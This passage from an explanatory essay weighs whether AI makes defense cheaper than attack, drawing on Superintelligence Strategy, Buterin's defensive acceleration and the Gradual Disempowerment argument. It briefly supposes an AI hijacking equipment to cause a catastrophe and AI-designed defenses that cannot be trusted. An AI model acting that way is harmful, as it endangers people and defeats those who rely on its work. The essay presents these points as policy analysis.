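If AI makes guards and raiders cheaper by the same factor, the share of resources spent on defense does not change, because neither side gains on the other. In practice one side may gain for a time, as Ukraine did with its interceptor drones until Russia switched to faster attack drones. If AI instead makes only the defender's ordinary work four times as productive, the share spent on defense doubles from one third to two thirds, because there is more to steal and a raider still gives up no more than before by stealing instead of working. The defender still ends up with twice as many goods, because the gain in productivity outweighs the halving of the resources left for ordinary work.

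The burden would stay at 33 percent if would-be raiders could also earn four times as much from honest work. Sharing the gains from AI could therefore reduce what a rich group has to spend on defense, although it wouldn't deter attackers who aren't after money.

But AI could weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation, a cheap form of defense that some countries already have. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists possible inventions that could reveal nuclear submarines, find mobile missile launchers or stop an enemy's missiles. Countries that rely on this threat would then need more launchers or some other protection. Nobody has built these inventions, so the cost of responding to them can't yet be estimated well.

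The paper also describes a new kind of deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. It says such sabotage would be relatively easy, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. If so, stopping such a rival might cost a country little, but protecting its own data centers from sabotage might cost a great deal.

### A safe country whose people lose power

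Automated forces could protect a country's share of resources while its people lose theirs. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

A government that relies on soldiers and police can't treat the families they come from too badly, because its own forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Machines that always obey would remove both limits, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

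Taxes have a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil money. Both can manage without productive citizens, so both have less reason to educate them or listen to them.

Competition between countries makes automated defense hard to avoid. A country that keeps human soldiers to preserve its citizens' influence may fall behind a rival that uses machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise argues that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, so governments would have little choice but to rely on automated defenses.

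A dispute between the US military and Anthropic shows how this pressure can work. DL News reported that Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, gave Anthropic a deadline to grant the military broad access to its models. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to invoke a law that lets the government direct private industry. Buterin publicly urged Anthropic not to back down, saying that people want fewer fully autonomous weapons and fewer mass violations of privacy.

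Suppose a country holds 30 percent of the world's resources and ordinary citizens control two thirds of them through their property and votes, which gives them 20 percent of the world's resources. Automation then cuts the country's defense burden from 3 percent to 1 percent, and the country keeps its 30 percent. If its citizens now control only a tenth of the country's resources, their share of the world's resources falls to 3 percent. An analyst who treated the country as one group would count this as a success.

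*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. People might notice this loss and use their remaining votes and property to stop it. Income that doesn't depend on citizens doesn't always weaken democracy, either. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Countries that legally limit automated forces before coming to depend on them may therefore do better than the oil comparison suggests.

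### Why informed people disagree

Buterin thinks that deliberate investment can make defense cheaper than attack. His program, *defensive acceleration*, would speed up the development of technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that free societies do best when defense is easy, because when it is hard, people either fight each other or accept the rule of the strongest.

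Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that the world should spread technology that mostly helps defenders. But they think defense often lags behind attack in biology and infrastructure, so they also want states to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists.

| Position | What it assumes | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defense often lags (*Superintelligence Strategy*) | AI removes the main obstacles for attackers, and cures arrive too late | Laboratory skill remains an obstacle, or precautions stop outbreaks without a cure |
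| Investment can make defense cheaper (*d/acc*) | People build and install defenses before attackers become much more capable | AI advances too quickly, or people won't pay for protection that mostly helps others |
| Defense can become cheap while citizens lose power (*Gradual Disempowerment*) | Governments listen to citizens mainly because they need them | Laws, elections and property protect citizens even when the government doesn't need their labor |

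Buterin says the best objection to his view is that there may not be enough time. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, filters and fast vaccines may arrive too late, and the world would also have to slow down dangerous technology.

In response, he first suggests making people legally liable for harm from AI. The owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe could be liable too, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, large AI machines might stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week. He is wary of rules that depend on governments, because governments usually exempt their own militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of a catastrophe.

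In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin disputes how easily a biological attack would succeed in the AI 2027 scenario, where superhuman AI leads to either utopia or annihilation by 2030. But if AI systems design the air testers, filters and vaccines that people depend on, those defenses will be only as trustworthy as the systems that designed them. His hope for defense is more plausible if several independent groups have advanced AI and can check one another's work.

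In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin also argued that an advantage for attackers in one area isn't necessarily a disaster, because defenders may have an advantage elsewhere. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but it isn't clear that they made war as a whole favor the attacker. Savings in one area can also help pay for defense in another. If the cost of computer security fell by 1 percent of output, the savings could buy the hypothetical ultraviolet lamps for the whole world three times over. But secure computers can't stop a biological virus, so the savings help against one only if there is a biological defense worth buying.

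### Evidence that would help settle the question

A larger laboratory trial with current models would show whether AI has lowered the barrier for beginners. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group, instead of 77, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate. If AI made no difference in a trial that large, the case that defense must lag in biology would be much weaker.

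It would help to know how long defenders take to get from identifying a new virus to having a tested vaccine, and whether AI shortens this more than it shortens an attacker's work. Researchers could also install clean-air systems in randomly chosen schools and offices and count infections. If infections fell sharply at a price most countries could afford, Buterin's position would look much stronger.

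To learn whether AI makes physical defense cheaper, researchers would need to follow similar businesses or towns as machines replaced guards, and add up what each spent on security and what it still lost to attacks. If this total fell as a share of output, automation would be lowering the real cost of protection. The price of security alone would not be enough to show this, because automation may also make attacks cheaper.

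To test Kulveit and colleagues' concern, researchers could check whether governments that automate their armies and police later restrict protest, weaken elections or spend less on public services than similar governments that don't. These effects might take decades to appear. A government might also automate because it already planned to restrict its citizens, so researchers would need to establish the order of events as well as compare governments.
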